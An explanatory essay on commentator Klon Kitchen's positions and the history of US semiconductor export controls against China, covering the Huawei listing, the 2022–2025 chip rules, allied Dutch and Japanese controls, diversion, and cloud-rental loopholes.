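# Klon Kitchen on US semiconductor export controls against China

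## Who Klon Kitchen is and what he argued before October 2022

Klon Kitchen is an American commentator on technology and national security. He has written about China for most of the period in which the US government has tried to hold back the Chinese chip industry. The government's main instrument is the export control, a rule that forbids sending listed goods, software or know-how abroad without a government license. Since 2018 it has used these controls to limit China's access to advanced semiconductors, the chips used for artificial intelligence (AI), and to the machines that make them. Two of Kitchen's views conflict on this policy. He considers China a threat to national security, which is the reason for banning chip sales to it, but he also distrusts government direction of private industry, which such a ban involves.

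### From intelligence work to a corporate advisory firm

Kitchen began his career in counterterrorism. He had a degree in biblical studies and had applied to the FBI when the September 11, 2001 attacks happened, and the Defense Department recruited him soon after. On The Bill Walton Show (2019), an interview program, he said he spent his early years tracking individual terrorists, with deployments to Afghanistan and Pakistan, and then moved into counterproliferation, the effort to keep chemical, biological and nuclear weapons from spreading. Of all his intelligence work, counterproliferation is the most similar to export controls, since both try to deny a rival the means to build something.

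After more than 15 years in intelligence, Kitchen became national security adviser to Senator Ben Sasse, a Nebraska Republican, and staff director of the Senate Banking subcommittee on national security and international trade and finance. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank in Washington, then made him its first senior fellow for technology, national security and science policy. He later directed its Center for Technology Policy before leaving for the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), another conservative think tank, according to the National Security Institute's biographical page, *Klon Kitchen*. While in these jobs, he also wrote a newsletter, The Kitchen Sync. He said its readers ranged from curious laypeople to senior policymakers and technology executives. The newsletter later moved to The Dispatch, a conservative online magazine, and was renamed The Current.

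Beacon Global Strategies (2023) announced on February 2, 2023 that Kitchen had recently joined as managing director and would lead its Global Technology Policy Practice. Beacon, a bipartisan Washington firm founded in 2013, sells companies advice on national-security policy, which it describes as strategies to "mitigate business risk, drive growth" and cope with geopolitics. In January 2026 the firm added a practice for export controls and industrial strategy. Semicon Leaders Asia's *Beacon Global Strategies Launches New Export Control Practice* (2026) names Meghan Harris, not Kitchen, as its head and Kevin Kurland, until recently a senior official at the agency that writes the controls, as an adviser.

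Beacon, Kitchen's employer since early 2023, earns its fees from companies with a stake in government technology policy, which is relevant to anything he has written since then. Its public description names no chip company among its clients, so an outsider cannot tell whether a particular rule would help or hurt a client. Kitchen also kept a nonresident fellowship at AEI, which was still publishing him in March 2026. His writing on Huawei, and nearly everything else below, predates his job at Beacon and is therefore a useful baseline.

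### How a license, a list and a long-arm rule work

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), a small agency in the Commerce Department, writes and enforces the chip controls. In the New York Times article *The Agency at the Center of America's Tech Fight With China*, Swanson (2021) described lobbyists and lawmakers competing to influence BIS because it decides which technologies companies may export.

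BIS usually starts by putting an item on the Commerce Control List, which consists largely of "dual-use" goods, those with both civilian and military uses. Whether a sale needs a license depends on the item, the destination country, the buyer and the purpose. If it does, the exporter applies to BIS, which grants or refuses the license. BIS often announces in advance whether it will presume approval, presume denial or decide case by case for a particular class of buyer. Much of a control's effect therefore depends on how BIS uses its discretion, and two administrations can apply the same rule very differently.

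Until 2020, BIS waived the license requirement for some dual-use exports to Chinese military companies if the items were for non-military uses. BIS tightened those requirements that year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). The waiver bears directly on Kitchen's argument because it made sense only if a Chinese company could keep its civilian and military business apart.

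The Entity List names foreign organizations that BIS considers involved, or likely to become involved, in activity against US security or foreign-policy interests. Anyone who wants to send them controlled items needs a license, which BIS often refuses. In May 2019 BIS added Huawei, China's largest maker of telecommunications equipment and at that time also one of the world's biggest phone makers. American suppliers of chips and chip-design software then needed a license to keep selling to it.

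The listing left two large gaps. First, it covered only the parts of Huawei that BIS had named. In November 2020 Huawei sold its Honor business to a consortium tied to the Chinese government, and BIS never listed Honor. The new company could then resume buying technology from American and other foreign firms, even though Huawei had reportedly transferred some of its research teams to it. Second, Huawei designed many of its own chips and had them made outside the United States, and a chip shipped from Taiwan to China might never come under American jurisdiction.

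BIS addressed the geographic gap in 2020 with the foreign direct product rule, which extends US controls to goods made abroad with US technology, software or equipment. Under the expanded rule, a factory in Taiwan that uses American machines or design software to make a processor for Huawei needs a license from BIS, even though neither the factory nor Huawei is American. Because advanced chip factories everywhere depend on some American tools, the rule let Washington restrict sales to Huawei by nearly all of its possible suppliers.

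The controls damaged Huawei, but the damage did not last in the form Washington wanted. *In Chip Race, China Gives Huawei the Steering Wheel*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), credits the controls with effectively cutting the company off from 5G, the fifth generation of wireless technology, until it launched a new 5G phone in August 2023. *Backfire* (2025), from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology-policy think tank, argues that Huawei is now more innovative than it was before the restrictions, and that they also hurt American firms. Huawei's recovery is good evidence that the controls did not destroy the company, but weaker evidence that they *helped* it, because China had been pursuing a self-sufficient chip industry as national policy since 2014, and some of Huawei's effort would surely have come anyway.

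### Why Kitchen wanted Huawei out

A month before the listing, Kitchen argued in the Heritage Foundation's *The U.S. Must Treat China as a National Security Threat to 5G Networks* (2019) that Beijing pursues "civil-military fusion", a policy of joining private industry to the defense establishment. His main example was Huawei, which the state subsidizes and which security officials in several allied countries accuse of espionage. He wrote that Chinese law requires every company to assist the intelligence services and gives those services access to any server in the country. Kitchen concluded that "the only safe assumption" is that the government will exploit any data a company holds in China, whether or not the company is willing to spy.

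This argument rests on the Chinese state's legal power over companies rather than on proven conduct. Its strength is that it doesn't require evidence of wrongdoing by Huawei, but this is also a weakness, because no amount of good behavior by Huawei could count against it. It also applies equally to every Chinese company, which matters a great deal for chips. If the state can call on any company, a Chinese buyer's promise to use a processor only for civilian work is worth little, and an export policy that separates good Chinese customers from bad ones relies on a distinction that Beijing can remove at any time.

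Kitchen's recommendations concerned what came into the United States, unlike the Entity List, which restricts exports. He did not propose cutting off Huawei's supply of chips. He wanted Washington to keep untrusted equipment out of American networks, block investments by companies with a record of insecure products, tell industry more about the threat, and urge Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand to adopt similar exclusions. He also wanted the military to prepare to operate over Chinese-built networks, since Huawei already held about 30 percent of the world market in mobile communications and might win half of the 5G market.

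When Kitchen looked back on the listing that November, he confused limits on Huawei's sales in the United States with limits on its American supplies. He told Walton that the administration had put Huawei on the Treasury's Entity List, which limited both. The list belongs to the Commerce Department and governs supplies; keeping Huawei's products out of American networks takes other legal powers. The mistake is minor, but it fits his work in 2019, when he focused on hostile equipment in American networks and gave little thought to how licensing worked.

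In the Heritage paper, Kitchen rejected a government-built 5G network, which some in Washington had proposed as the way to keep China out. He cited Amtrak and the Postal Service as warnings of what happens when government runs a commercial service. "When it comes to national security I'm pretty aggressive," he told Walton. "But I'm about outcomes."

### China as a competitor

In the Walton interview, Kitchen called China a "systemic peer competitor", unlike Russia, Iran or North Korea, because it was so deeply integrated into the American economy. He had no objection in principle to a prosperous China, but he complained that Beijing had decided it must dominate technology in general and ten industries in particular, and that it meant to push the United States aside in doing so. He also warned against treating the Chinese as "10 feet tall and bulletproof", because their system had problems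 of its own.

Kitchen overgeneralized there when he described joint ventures, the surrender of intellectual property and Communist Party members on the board as standard terms for doing business in China. The Congressional Research Service says only that Beijing requires firms in strategic sectors to work with a partner tied to the government. But semiconductors are one of those sectors, so his point about pressure to hand over technology largely holds for chips.

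Kitchen said Chinese firms had skipped years of research by stealing American designs, and had done it so well that "they're legitimately innovating on their own now". That makes the threat more serious, but it also weakens the case for denial, because a country that can invent for itself has less to lose when foreign suppliers cut it off. ITIF based its criticism of the Huawei controls on much the same observation. The usual answer, which Kitchen did not give in 2019, is that chips are an exception, because China still depended on foreign machines and factories long after it had caught up in telecommunications equipment.

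Kitchen told Walton that replacing Huawei with Nokia or Ericsson, the two European suppliers, would remove only part of the danger, because their own supply chains depended so heavily on China. He thought the threat would last as long as technical supply chains existed.

### Chip supply and the subsidies

By early 2021, Washington's supply-chain worries centered on Taiwan. In *Monday Brief for 08 March 2021*, Kitchen (2021) noted that the new Biden administration was seeking closer partnerships with Taiwan's chip companies and had ordered a review of technology supply chains. He also covered the final report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had created in 2018. He quoted its warning that the vast majority of cutting-edge chips came from a single plant separated from China by 110 miles of water, and its recommendation that Washington spend perhaps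 $35 billion to revive chipmaking at home.

The warning and the figure came from the commission. Kitchen's response was favorable but guarded. He liked the report's realism about power, and he listed better domestic chip manufacturing among its calls for a radical change in how the country approaches research. He wrote that some people would dismiss all this as "a wishlist of federal spending" and an invitation to government overreach, and that those risks were real, but so were the threats. He argued that the United States did not have to "out-China, China", a phrase he had also used with Walton, but that it did need "deep, but voluntary, collaborations" between government and business.

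The word *voluntary* fits subsidies better than export controls, because a chipmaker can turn down a grant but not a license requirement. The 2021 brief does not explain how far Kitchen would go when a company's interest in the Chinese market could not be reconciled with the government's view of security, although in 2019 he had already told Walton that such companies were making decisions with consequences well beyond their own profits.

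Later that year, Kitchen published "Pull US AI Research Out of China" in *The Current*. Its subtitle praised international scientific collaboration except where it fuels a despotic power's repression and aggression. His concern had shifted from Chinese equipment in American networks to American knowledge in Chinese hands, which export controls exist to address.

The CHIPS and Science Act, which became law in August 2022, dealt with the manufacturing side. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2022), the act's main chip fund of $52.7 billion included $39 billion for manufacturing incentives (slightly more than the commission had suggested), $11 billion for research and development, and $2.7 billion for other purposes. A separate $1.5 billion went to wireless supply chains, where Kitchen had complained in 2019 that the country had no good alternative to Huawei. The act also gave companies a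 25 percent tax credit for investment in chipmaking, according to Stratechery's *An Interview with Dan Kim and Hassan Khan About CHIPS*. The show notes for *Secret Agent Klon* (2022), a late July episode of the podcast The Remnant with Kitchen as guest, listed his article "When the Chips Are Down", but it is unclear whether he backed the subsidies in the form that Congress passed.

Two months after the act, the Biden administration issued broad restrictions on chip exports to China in October 2022. Kitchen had already said in the March 2021 brief how he would judge such a policy. He credited Biden's team with acting "thoughtfully, coherently, and aggressively" on China, but added that these were the easy days. "This is a long game," he wrote. He expected that once the strategy took effect, Beijing would retaliate against the American economy and alliances, and the White House would then either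 stick with the strategy or start looking for "off-ramps to lessen the pain".

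## The October 2022 chip rules and the effort to bring in allies

The Biden administration published its chip rules on October 7, 2022. No comment by Kitchen on the rules, or on the allied controls that followed, has turned up. The best guide to how he saw the problem these measures addressed is his closest known piece, *Espionage With Chinese Characteristics*, a history essay published in The Dispatch, probably in late 2022. In it he argued that China's rise had been "highly dependent on industrial and technological espionage" and that the habit had a very long history.

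Kitchen started with China's defeats by the West in the Opium Wars and by Japan in 1895. Chinese leaders concluded they had to modernize to survive but did not want to give up their culture. Late Qing reformers settled on a formula called *ti-yong*, in which China would put foreign technology to practical use (*yong*) and keep its own essence (*ti*). Kitchen thought the same idea lay behind Beijing's present-day programs "with Chinese characteristics".

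If Kitchen is right about this history, China has a lot to lose when suppliers stop selling, though a government practiced in theft will not give up just because BIS refuses a license. His emphasis on espionage applies less well to chips, because Chinese companies bought their best AI processors and most of their advanced chipmaking equipment openly. The October rules were aimed at these lawful sales, which catching spies would not stop.

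### What the rules restricted

Part of the policy became public at the end of August 2022, when Nvidia disclosed that the US government had restricted its sales of high-performance chips to China. According to TechNode's *US bans Nvidia and AMD from shipping high-performance GPU chips to China* (2022), the order covered at least two Nvidia products, the A100 and the forthcoming H100, and one from AMD. China then accounted for about a quarter of each company's revenue. The disclosure caused weeks of confusion and criticism, and CSIS's *Choking off China’s Access to the Future of AI* argues that the policy made sense only once the rest of it appeared in October.

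BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, the text of the rule, cited China's military modernization, including weapons of mass destruction, and human rights abuses as reasons for the controls. It also cited military-civil fusion, which was central to Kitchen's 2019 case against Huawei. The rule therefore required a license for the whole country instead of for named companies, as Kitchen's argument had suggested.

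Berkeley Lab's *U.S. Drops New Export Controls* divides the rule into new control-list entries for chips and equipment, wider foreign direct product rules, restrictions on particular users and uses, and limits on the activities of "US persons", which include American companies, citizens and permanent residents. US persons now needed a license to help an advanced Chinese chip plant, even if nothing they supplied was American. These limits allowed the rule to cover engineers' know-how, which is hard to put on a list of goods.

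Whether equipment needed a license depended largely on the plant receiving it. BIS (2022) said in a briefing that month that it had restricted "any U.S. tools or components" going to a Chinese plant capable of making logic or memory chips above certain thresholds. For logic chips, which do calculations, the threshold was the 16- or 14-nanometer generation, or any chip with the three-dimensional transistors introduced at about that point. (The nanometer figure labels a manufacturing generation, and smaller numbers are more advanced.) For memory chips, the thresholds were 18 nanometers for DRAM, a computer's working memory, and 128 layers for NAND flash, which stores data. Even an ordinary American pump or spare part could therefore need a license if it was going to a plant that could make such chips.

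The Diplomat (2023) noted that BIS would deny license applications by default, which amounted to a ban on those sales, and that because its thresholds were fixed, the rule would cover more goods each year as technology advanced. A chip that was exceptional in 2022 would still need a license a few years later, when it had become ordinary. The rule was therefore designed to widen the gap between what China could buy and what everyone else could.

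### Why the A100 needed a license and the A800 did not

The original limit on AI chips had two parts, and a chip needed a license only if it reached both. For the part that measured computing power, BIS multiplied the number of operations a chip performs per second, in trillions, by the length in bits of the numbers it works on, and set the limit at 4,800. A chip that does half as many operations on numbers twice as long gets the same score, so a designer can't avoid the limit by quoting speed at a different precision.

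The other part measured how fast a chip exchanges data with other chips. Hackaday's *Chinese Chips Are Being Artificially Slowed to Dodge US Export Regulations* (2022) gives the figure as 600 gigabytes per second, counting traffic in both directions but excluding traffic to volatile memory. Link speed matters because no single chip can train a large AI model. Developers split the work among hundreds or thousands of chips, which must keep exchanging intermediate results, and slow links leave them idle.

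Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. Multiplying 312 by 16 gives 4,992, just above the computing limit of 4,800. Its links run at 600 gigabytes per second, exactly the other limit, so the chip reached both and needed a license. Nvidia then made the A800 for the Chinese market. It computed as fast as the A100, but Nvidia had cut its links to 400 gigabytes per second, so it could be exported to China without a license.

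BIS had anticipated that a chipmaker might use software to slow a chip, so the limit also covered chips that a customer could reprogram to reach 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told investors in November 2022 that the A800's limit was in the hardware, and that the chip met the government's test "in letter and in spirit". GP Bullhound, an investment firm that quoted his remarks in its newsletter, questioned whether the chip met the spirit of the test, since Chinese companies could still train models with the slower chips, although training took longer and cost more.

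The double test was poorly designed because it limited only the communication between chips, not their computing power, and good engineers can reorganize a training run so that its chips communicate less. The International Center for Law and Economics (ICLE) notes that later versions of the rule relied mainly on computing performance. The first, in October 2023, closed the gap that had allowed A800 exports to China.

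### Why Washington needed the Netherlands and Japan

Chipmaking equipment posed a different problem, because American firms do not make all of it. The most important step in a chip plant is lithography, in which a machine uses light to print circuit patterns on silicon. The most advanced lithography machines use extreme ultraviolet light, and only ASML, a Dutch company, makes them. The Dutch government had kept those machines out of China since 2019. ASML also leads the market for the older deep ultraviolet machines, ahead of the Japanese firms Nikon and Canon. Other Japanese companies, such as Tokyo Electron, compete with American suppliers of the machines that coat and etch the silicon.

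BIS therefore began where it could act alone, with 11 types of advanced American equipment that had no foreign substitute, according to CSIS's *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal*. CSIS says Washington did not wait for the allies because Chinese firms were buying machines as fast as they could in expectation of controls, and because it wanted to show that it would bear the same costs it was about to ask of them.

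In a less flattering account, The Diplomat pointed out that the administration had courted its allies for months but failed to get their agreement before publishing the rules, whereas a wide coalition backed the controls on Russia. The trade lawyer Clete Willems, in WorldECR's *US must work closer with allies over semiconductor exports rules*, complained that Dutch and Japanese companies had at first suggested the rule would help their business in China, while American companies expected heavy losses. Fischer (2023), in *Silicon Curtain*, saw the episode as evidence that Washington struggles to win the allied support its controls need to last.

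The Netherlands and Japan agreed in January 2023 to impose their own controls. According to A&O Shearman's *The Netherlands joins the U.S. in restricting semiconductor exports to China*, the American measures might set China's chip industry back a decade, but with Dutch and Japanese help it might recover in a couple of years. The Dutch trade minister, Liesje Schreinemacher, outlined her government's plan to parliament on March 8. Japan's rules took effect on July 23 and required licenses for 23 types of equipment, covering most of the steps in making a chip. The Dutch rules, which took effect on September 1, were narrower and applied mainly to ASML's better deep ultraviolet machines and certain tools for depositing thin layers of material. Neither government named China as the target.

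By then, nine to eleven months had passed since the American rule. The MIT Center for International Studies mentions a surge in exports of chipmaking equipment to China during this time, and the Dutch government let ASML keep filling some orders until the end of 2023. Acting first may have been the only way for the United States to get its allies to act, but it gave Chinese chipmakers most of a year's notice of which machines to buy.

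### What allied governments can and cannot forbid

Countries have traditionally coordinated such controls through the Wassenaar Arrangement, under which more than forty states agree on a common list of sensitive goods. BIS said in October 2022 that it meant to propose its chip limits there the following year. The proposal was unlikely to succeed. *Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Export Controls*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, notes that Wassenaar works by consensus and that Russia is a member. BIS's briefing said the new chip entries would trigger license requirements for Russia too, so Russia would have had to approve limits on itself.

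Each ally therefore had to act under its own law. The Dutch could act without the rest of the European Union because Article 9 of the EU's export regulation covers national measures (Mayer Brown, 2023). It lets a member state, for reasons of public security or human rights, require licenses for goods that are not on the common European list. A Dutch rule of this kind does not automatically bind a German supplier.

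Allen and Goldston (2025), in *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority*, sort export controls by whether they restrict listed goods, particular users, particular uses or services. Allied governments are best equipped to control listed goods, and they often lack a close equivalent of the Entity List or the foreign direct product rule. A Dutch license requirement can keep a given model of lithography machine out of China, but it does much less to stop the sale of a slightly older model to a plant that will use it for advanced chips, or to stop a technician from repairing a machine already there.

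Willems welcomed the January agreement at the time but warned that it could be "a Pyrrhic victory" unless the allies copied the American limits on persons, end uses and re-exports. Full parity with the United States was a high standard, and he was speaking up for American companies that were losing sales to foreign competitors. Even so, most of the later arguments between Washington and its allies have been about those limits.

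In 2023, Kitchen's writing on Europe shifted from his earlier call for common exclusions of Huawei to criticism of the EU. The National Security Institute lists his article "EU Risks US Vulnerabilities in Tech Race With China", dated June 13, 2023, in The Messenger, a short-lived news site. The Dispatch's one-line summary of another piece is that helping to enforce the EU's Digital Markets Act "will serve only to help China". The act imposes competition rules on the largest online platforms, most of them American.

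Kitchen's complaint about the allies, as far as is known, was that their regulation weakened American firms and so helped Beijing. This was awkward given the chip controls, because in the same months Washington was asking the Dutch government to give up sales to China by ASML, Europe's most valuable technology company, for the sake of a common front. A Dutch official could fairly have asked why Europe should restrict its own leading company while regulating American ones more lightly.

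### The Huawei phone of August 2023

Huawei's comeback phone, the Mate 60 Pro, went on sale on August 29, 2023. SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, made the phone's main processor with a 7-nanometer process, well beyond the limit BIS had set for Chinese plants. Critics took the phone as evidence that the controls were failing, since it appeared less than a year after Washington issued its toughest rules ever. On the podcast ChinaTalk, a guest argued that SMIC's process was on par with the best that Intel was then selling, and the host, Jordan Schneider, added that both Huawei and SMIC were on the Entity List.

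The comparison with Intel made SMIC look closer to the leading edge than it was, because Intel had fallen behind. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, was already mass-producing 3-nanometer chips.

Timing is a better reply. SMIC had made 7-nanometer chips before the October rules existed. ChinaFile describes an earlier report on them by the analysis firm TechInsights. After that report, the Commerce Department told American toolmakers that it would widen its bans to equipment for anything below 14 nanometers. Stratechery likewise argued in September 2023 that the phone's chip should not have come as a surprise. The phone also reached shops three days before the Dutch license requirement began, so it could not show that the allied controls had failed, because the more important of the two sets was not yet in force. It showed how much SMIC could do with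 machines it already owned. Without extreme ultraviolet lithography, a plant can still print fine patterns by exposing the same layer several times with an older machine, but this takes more time and produces more defective chips.

The phone also fits Kitchen's history fairly well, as an example of foreign technology put to practical use. SMIC's engineers had worked out a difficult process themselves, as he had said in 2019 that Chinese firms could, but they ran it on Dutch, Japanese and American equipment. This suggests that the dependence he described still existed in 2023 for chipmaking machines, if no longer for the chips themselves.

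The reply based on timing has become less convincing over the years. ChinaTalk's *Biden's Final Export Control Salvo*, from December 2024, called the October 2022 rules excellent but found it "increasingly clear" that the controls were not slowing China's advanced chipmaking as intended. By then the Dutch and Japanese rules had been in force for more than a year. AEI's *The Lithography Loophole* reports that SMIC is developing a 5-nanometer process, at much higher cost than TSMC's equivalent. Kitchen has a fellowship at AEI, but the report is not evidence of his own view. CSIS's *The End of Export Controls* is more favorable to the equipment controls, which it says set China back years, but it says the chip bans sped up China's own efforts.

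These judgments are closer than they sound, because SMIC can be years behind where it would have been without the controls and still be advancing. TSMC began selling 5-nanometer chips in 2020 using extreme ultraviolet machines, which SMIC has never been able to buy. SMIC's high costs are what one would expect without those machines, but they are a weak barrier if the Chinese state is willing to cover them.

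### Allied controls on equipment since 2024

In December 2024 the Biden administration extended American jurisdiction over more foreign-made equipment but exempted countries with comparable controls, including Japan and the Netherlands. This gave allies a reason to tighten their laws, since their companies could then deal with their own governments instead of BIS. According to CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls*, the same package put the first country-wide limits on high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that sits beside an AI processor and feeds it data. Chinese firms had until then been able to buy it in huge volumes. South Korean companies make most of it, so the change also affected another ally.

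The Dutch government tightened its equipment controls again from April 1, 2025. AFP's *Dutch and US tighten controls on advanced chips tech* (2025) quotes the government as saying the change affected only a "very limited number of technologies and goods". The Trump administration wanted further restrictions. In *US pushes Netherlands, others to tighten export curbs*, van Gerven (2025) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce undersecretary in charge of BIS, told Congress that June that other countries were undermining American controls by "backfilling", meaning their companies were making sales that American companies had to refuse. He threatened to act unilaterally if the Netherlands and Japan did not cooperate. On equipment, neither the Biden nor the Trump administration had taken the off-ramps that Kitchen thought possible in 2021, and by the middle of 2025 both had asked allies for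 tighter controls.

The first of nine recommendations in *Selling the Forges of the Future*, a report by the House Select Committee on the CCP, was likewise to use incentives and leverage to bring Dutch and Japanese controls fully into line with America's. AEI's lithography report recommends that regulators judge a machine by what it can make, regardless of the buyer's declared use, and presume denial for lithography exports to all of China.

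In December 2025, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2025) proposed adding Germany and South Korea to the arrangement with the Netherlands and Japan. Germany matters because it supplies the optical systems inside lithography machines. CNAS also wanted to stop allied companies from maintaining the deep ultraviolet machines already in China, arguing that advanced Chinese plants had probably acquired equipment in violation of American controls and had made chips for restricted companies such as Huawei. Unlike limits on new sales, a maintenance ban would cover machines that SMIC and others bought before the Dutch rules took effect. It would also require allied governments to control a service, and many would first have to pass laws allowing them to do so.

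## Enforcement gaps and the contest for AI computing power since late 2023

Kitchen made his fullest known comments on the chip controls on July 18, 2023, when he testified on military AI to a House Armed Services subcommittee. This was six weeks before Huawei's phone went on sale. The witness list gave only his AEI fellowship, although he had already joined Beacon.

Kitchen's written statement, *AI Is a National Security Lifeline* (2023), divided the AI competition into algorithms, data and hardware. He wrote that a year earlier he would have given the United States the lead in algorithms and China the lead in data. He would have called hardware a "jump ball", because American firms designed the best chips but most of the factories lay "deep within China's sphere of influence". He now thought the advantage might be moving to the United States. For hardware, he cited a bipartisan consensus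 that was letting Washington "meaningfully constrain" China's access to graphics processing units (GPUs), the type of chip that Nvidia sells for AI work.

That reason doesn't address his earlier worry. Hardware had looked like a toss-up to him because of where the factories were. A ban on selling GPUs to China weakens China, but it doesn't move the factories or make American supply any safer.

Kitchen wanted the United States to build its own strength as well as deny technology to China, but he emphasized using AI over making chips. He cited a McKinsey estimate that generative AI could add $2.6 trillion to $4.4 trillion a year to the world economy, and argued that this new wealth should pay for a stronger military. By 2023, his focus had also shifted from American AI research in China to processors. *Pull US AI Research Out of China* (2021), which he wrote for Defense One with Bill Drexel,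 a research assistant at AEI, argued that American companies should close their AI labs in China because even research with no direct military purpose was likely to be put to military use.

The subcommittee's chairman, Mike Gallagher, asked about the main loophole at the time, which let Chinese companies keep buying the second-most-advanced chips. Kitchen answered that the October 2022 rules were "the first tranche", that government and industry were now tightening them, and that he had "high confidence" they would find the right way forward. Alexandr Wang, who ran the AI data company Scale AI, was less confident, citing reports that ByteDance and other Chinese companies had already bought billions of dollars' worth of GPUs that year. Earlier in the hearing, transcribed in the House Armed Services Committee's *Man and Machine* (2024), Kitchen had urged Congress to treat the difficulties of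 AI as "challenges that have to be managed, not solved", which describes the history of the chip limits since then fairly well.

### Chips built to sit under the limit

BIS revised the rules in October 2023, three months after the hearing. It dropped the link-speed test that had let Nvidia export the A800 and kept the computing score. Any chip that scored 4,800 or more now needed a license for export to China, however slowly it exchanged data with other chips.

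Companies could have evaded a limit based on the score alone by splitting one large processor into several small ones, each below the limit. BIS therefore added a measure of performance density, which is the score divided by the chip's area in square millimeters. It also added a lower tier of controls, starting at a score of 2,400 for most chips. BIS extended the license requirement to more than forty other countries, and to companies headquartered in China wherever they operated, so that those companies could not get chips through a foreign branch.

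Nvidia responded with the H20. It performs 148 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a score of 2,368, just under the lower tier. On ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY POD*, the researcher Lennart Heim called this the typical game, in which the government draws lines and "new chips get created right below those lines".

Nvidia also gave the H20 faster memory than the H100 had, a chip it could not sell to China. Training a model depends heavily on computing speed, but running a finished one depends more on memory speed, because the chip has to reread the model's stored numbers for every word it produces. The H20 was therefore good for running models, though poor for training them, and the 2023 limits did not cover memory speed.

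The December 2024 package restricted high-bandwidth memory stacks only when they were sold separately. Huawei needed such stacks for its own processors, but Nvidia could still ship an H20 with the memory already attached.

BIS was slow to use another of its powers. Since 2022 it had required a license for chips of almost any speed if they were going into a Chinese supercomputer above a certain size. *The H20 Problem*, from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, argued that H20 sales broke this rule and that the government was failing to enforce it. Shortly afterwards, Nvidia disclosed that the government had told it much the same. The company could no longer export the H20 to China and expected a charge of $5.5 billion, as Fortune (2025) reported that April. Kitchen's phrase "back and forth" fairly describes these exchanges between government and industry, but each round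 took a year or more, and Chinese companies could buy the latest permitted chip in the meantime.

### Diversion through third countries

Diversion is the shipment of controlled goods to a forbidden buyer through a third party or country. For example, a trading company in Southeast Asia might buy servers, declare that it will use them locally and then send them to China. Nvidia sells much of its output through server makers and distributors, so a chip may change hands several times before anyone breaks the law. Kitchen did not raise this problem at the hearing, and nothing by him on BIS staffing has turned up.

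Estimates of diversion are poor. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* cites analysts who believe that more than a million of Nvidia's downgraded chips have reached China through gray markets since October 2022. The figure is strange because Nvidia could lawfully sell these chips to China for most of that time, so buyers had little reason to smuggle them. It may well combine legal and illegal trade. It also excludes the chips that Nvidia could not sell to China at all, which smugglers have more to gain from.

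Congress has been considering the Chip Security Act, which would require companies to check whether their chips have been diverted, according to Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026). One way to do so is to time a signal between the chip and a server at a known location. No signal travels faster than light, so the delay sets an upper limit on the distance, and a chip that responds quickly enough to a server in Singapore cannot be in Beijing. This would spare BIS many in-person inspections, though it would not show who was using the chip.

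A shortage of staff only partly explains the weak enforcement. The Commerce Department said in 2024 that it was seeking more resources, but adding a company to an export-control list requires a decision more than it requires inspectors. Neil Zhu's *America Wants to Stop China's AI* (2026) describes how officials spent months discussing restrictions on Megaspeed, a Singapore-based Nvidia customer, but never added it to the list. Asked why, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent replied, "Commerce has the pen."

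On November 16, 2026, the administration required licenses for sales of advanced chips to buyers in named third countries that it suspected of being conduits to China. The controls concern Southeast Asia and Brazil. According to *Bessent vs Lutnick* (2026), the Treasury and the White House wrote them instead of Howard Lutnick's Commerce Department, which would normally have done so.

The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in its last days in January 2025, would have gone much further by capping exports of computing power to most of the world. Only 18 close allies would have been exempt from its complicated licensing requirements, according to ITIF's *Export Controls Should Advance US Semiconductor Leadership* (2025). The Trump administration withdrew the rule that May, before it took effect. Restricting nearly every country makes it hard for smugglers to reroute shipments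 through unlisted ones, but it annoys many more friendly governments than restricting a few countries would.

### Renting chips outside China

A Chinese company can also use controlled chips without importing them, by renting them in a data center abroad. It sends its data over the internet and gets back a trained model. Export controls apply to goods that cross a border, and the rented chips stay where they are. *Chinese entities turn to Amazon cloud and its rivals*, carried by the Lincoln Daily News in August 2024, reported that Chinese organizations were doing this through Amazon and other providers.

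Kitchen may have had this gap in mind in 2023. Right after praising the limits on GPUs, he wrote that "limiting Chinese cloud services would be an excellent next step". Read literally, this means restricting Chinese providers such as Alibaba, which would protect American data but would not stop anyone in China from renting Nvidia chips. His long complaint that day about the data Americans hand to TikTok gives some support to this reading. But the sentence comes in a passage about China's access to hardware, where limiting Chinese *customers* of cloud services makes more sense. If he meant customers, he identified the gap six months before the Commerce Department first proposed narrowing it.

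That proposal, in January 2024, would have required American cloud companies to verify their foreign customers and report those who trained large models capable of malicious cyber activity. The Diffusion Rule also took some limited steps, which went no further than the rest of the rule. The Carnegie Endowment records that the House passed a Remote Access Security Act in 2024, that the bill stalled in the Senate, and that a revised version had passed the House by May 2026. China hawks in both parties favor the bill. Industry groups and foreign governments are wary of giving Washington such broad authority over a service that crosses borders.

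Neither the October 2023 nor the December 2024 revision closed this gap, and its size is unknown. CNAS's *Closing the Remote Access Loop* (2026) says only that American cloud companies "could be" supplying the computing power Chinese developers lack. This uncertainty is an argument for customer checks, since nobody is currently required to measure how much these companies supply.

### The Gulf data centers

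At the 2023 hearing, Gallagher asked which "geopolitical swing states" the United States should cultivate in AI. Wang named the United Arab Emirates and India. Kitchen said he agreed completely, but then described a somewhat different plan, in which America would build "trusted technology ecosystems" with partners, particularly Western democracies. The Emirates are a wealthy monarchy with close business ties to China, so they fit the description of a swing state much better than that of a trusted partner.

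He wrote about the region again the following spring. The National Security Institute lists "The UAE's AI Dreams" and "Tech Tensions and AI Boom: A Double-Edged Sword for the Middle East" among his articles for AEI in March and April 2024. "A World Dividing", on US-China policy, appeared in February, "The remaking of AI supply chains" at the end of April, and "The US Must Secure Its Supremacy Against China in AI and Cloud Computing" in July. The titles show his topics that year, but not his position on chip sales to the Gulf.

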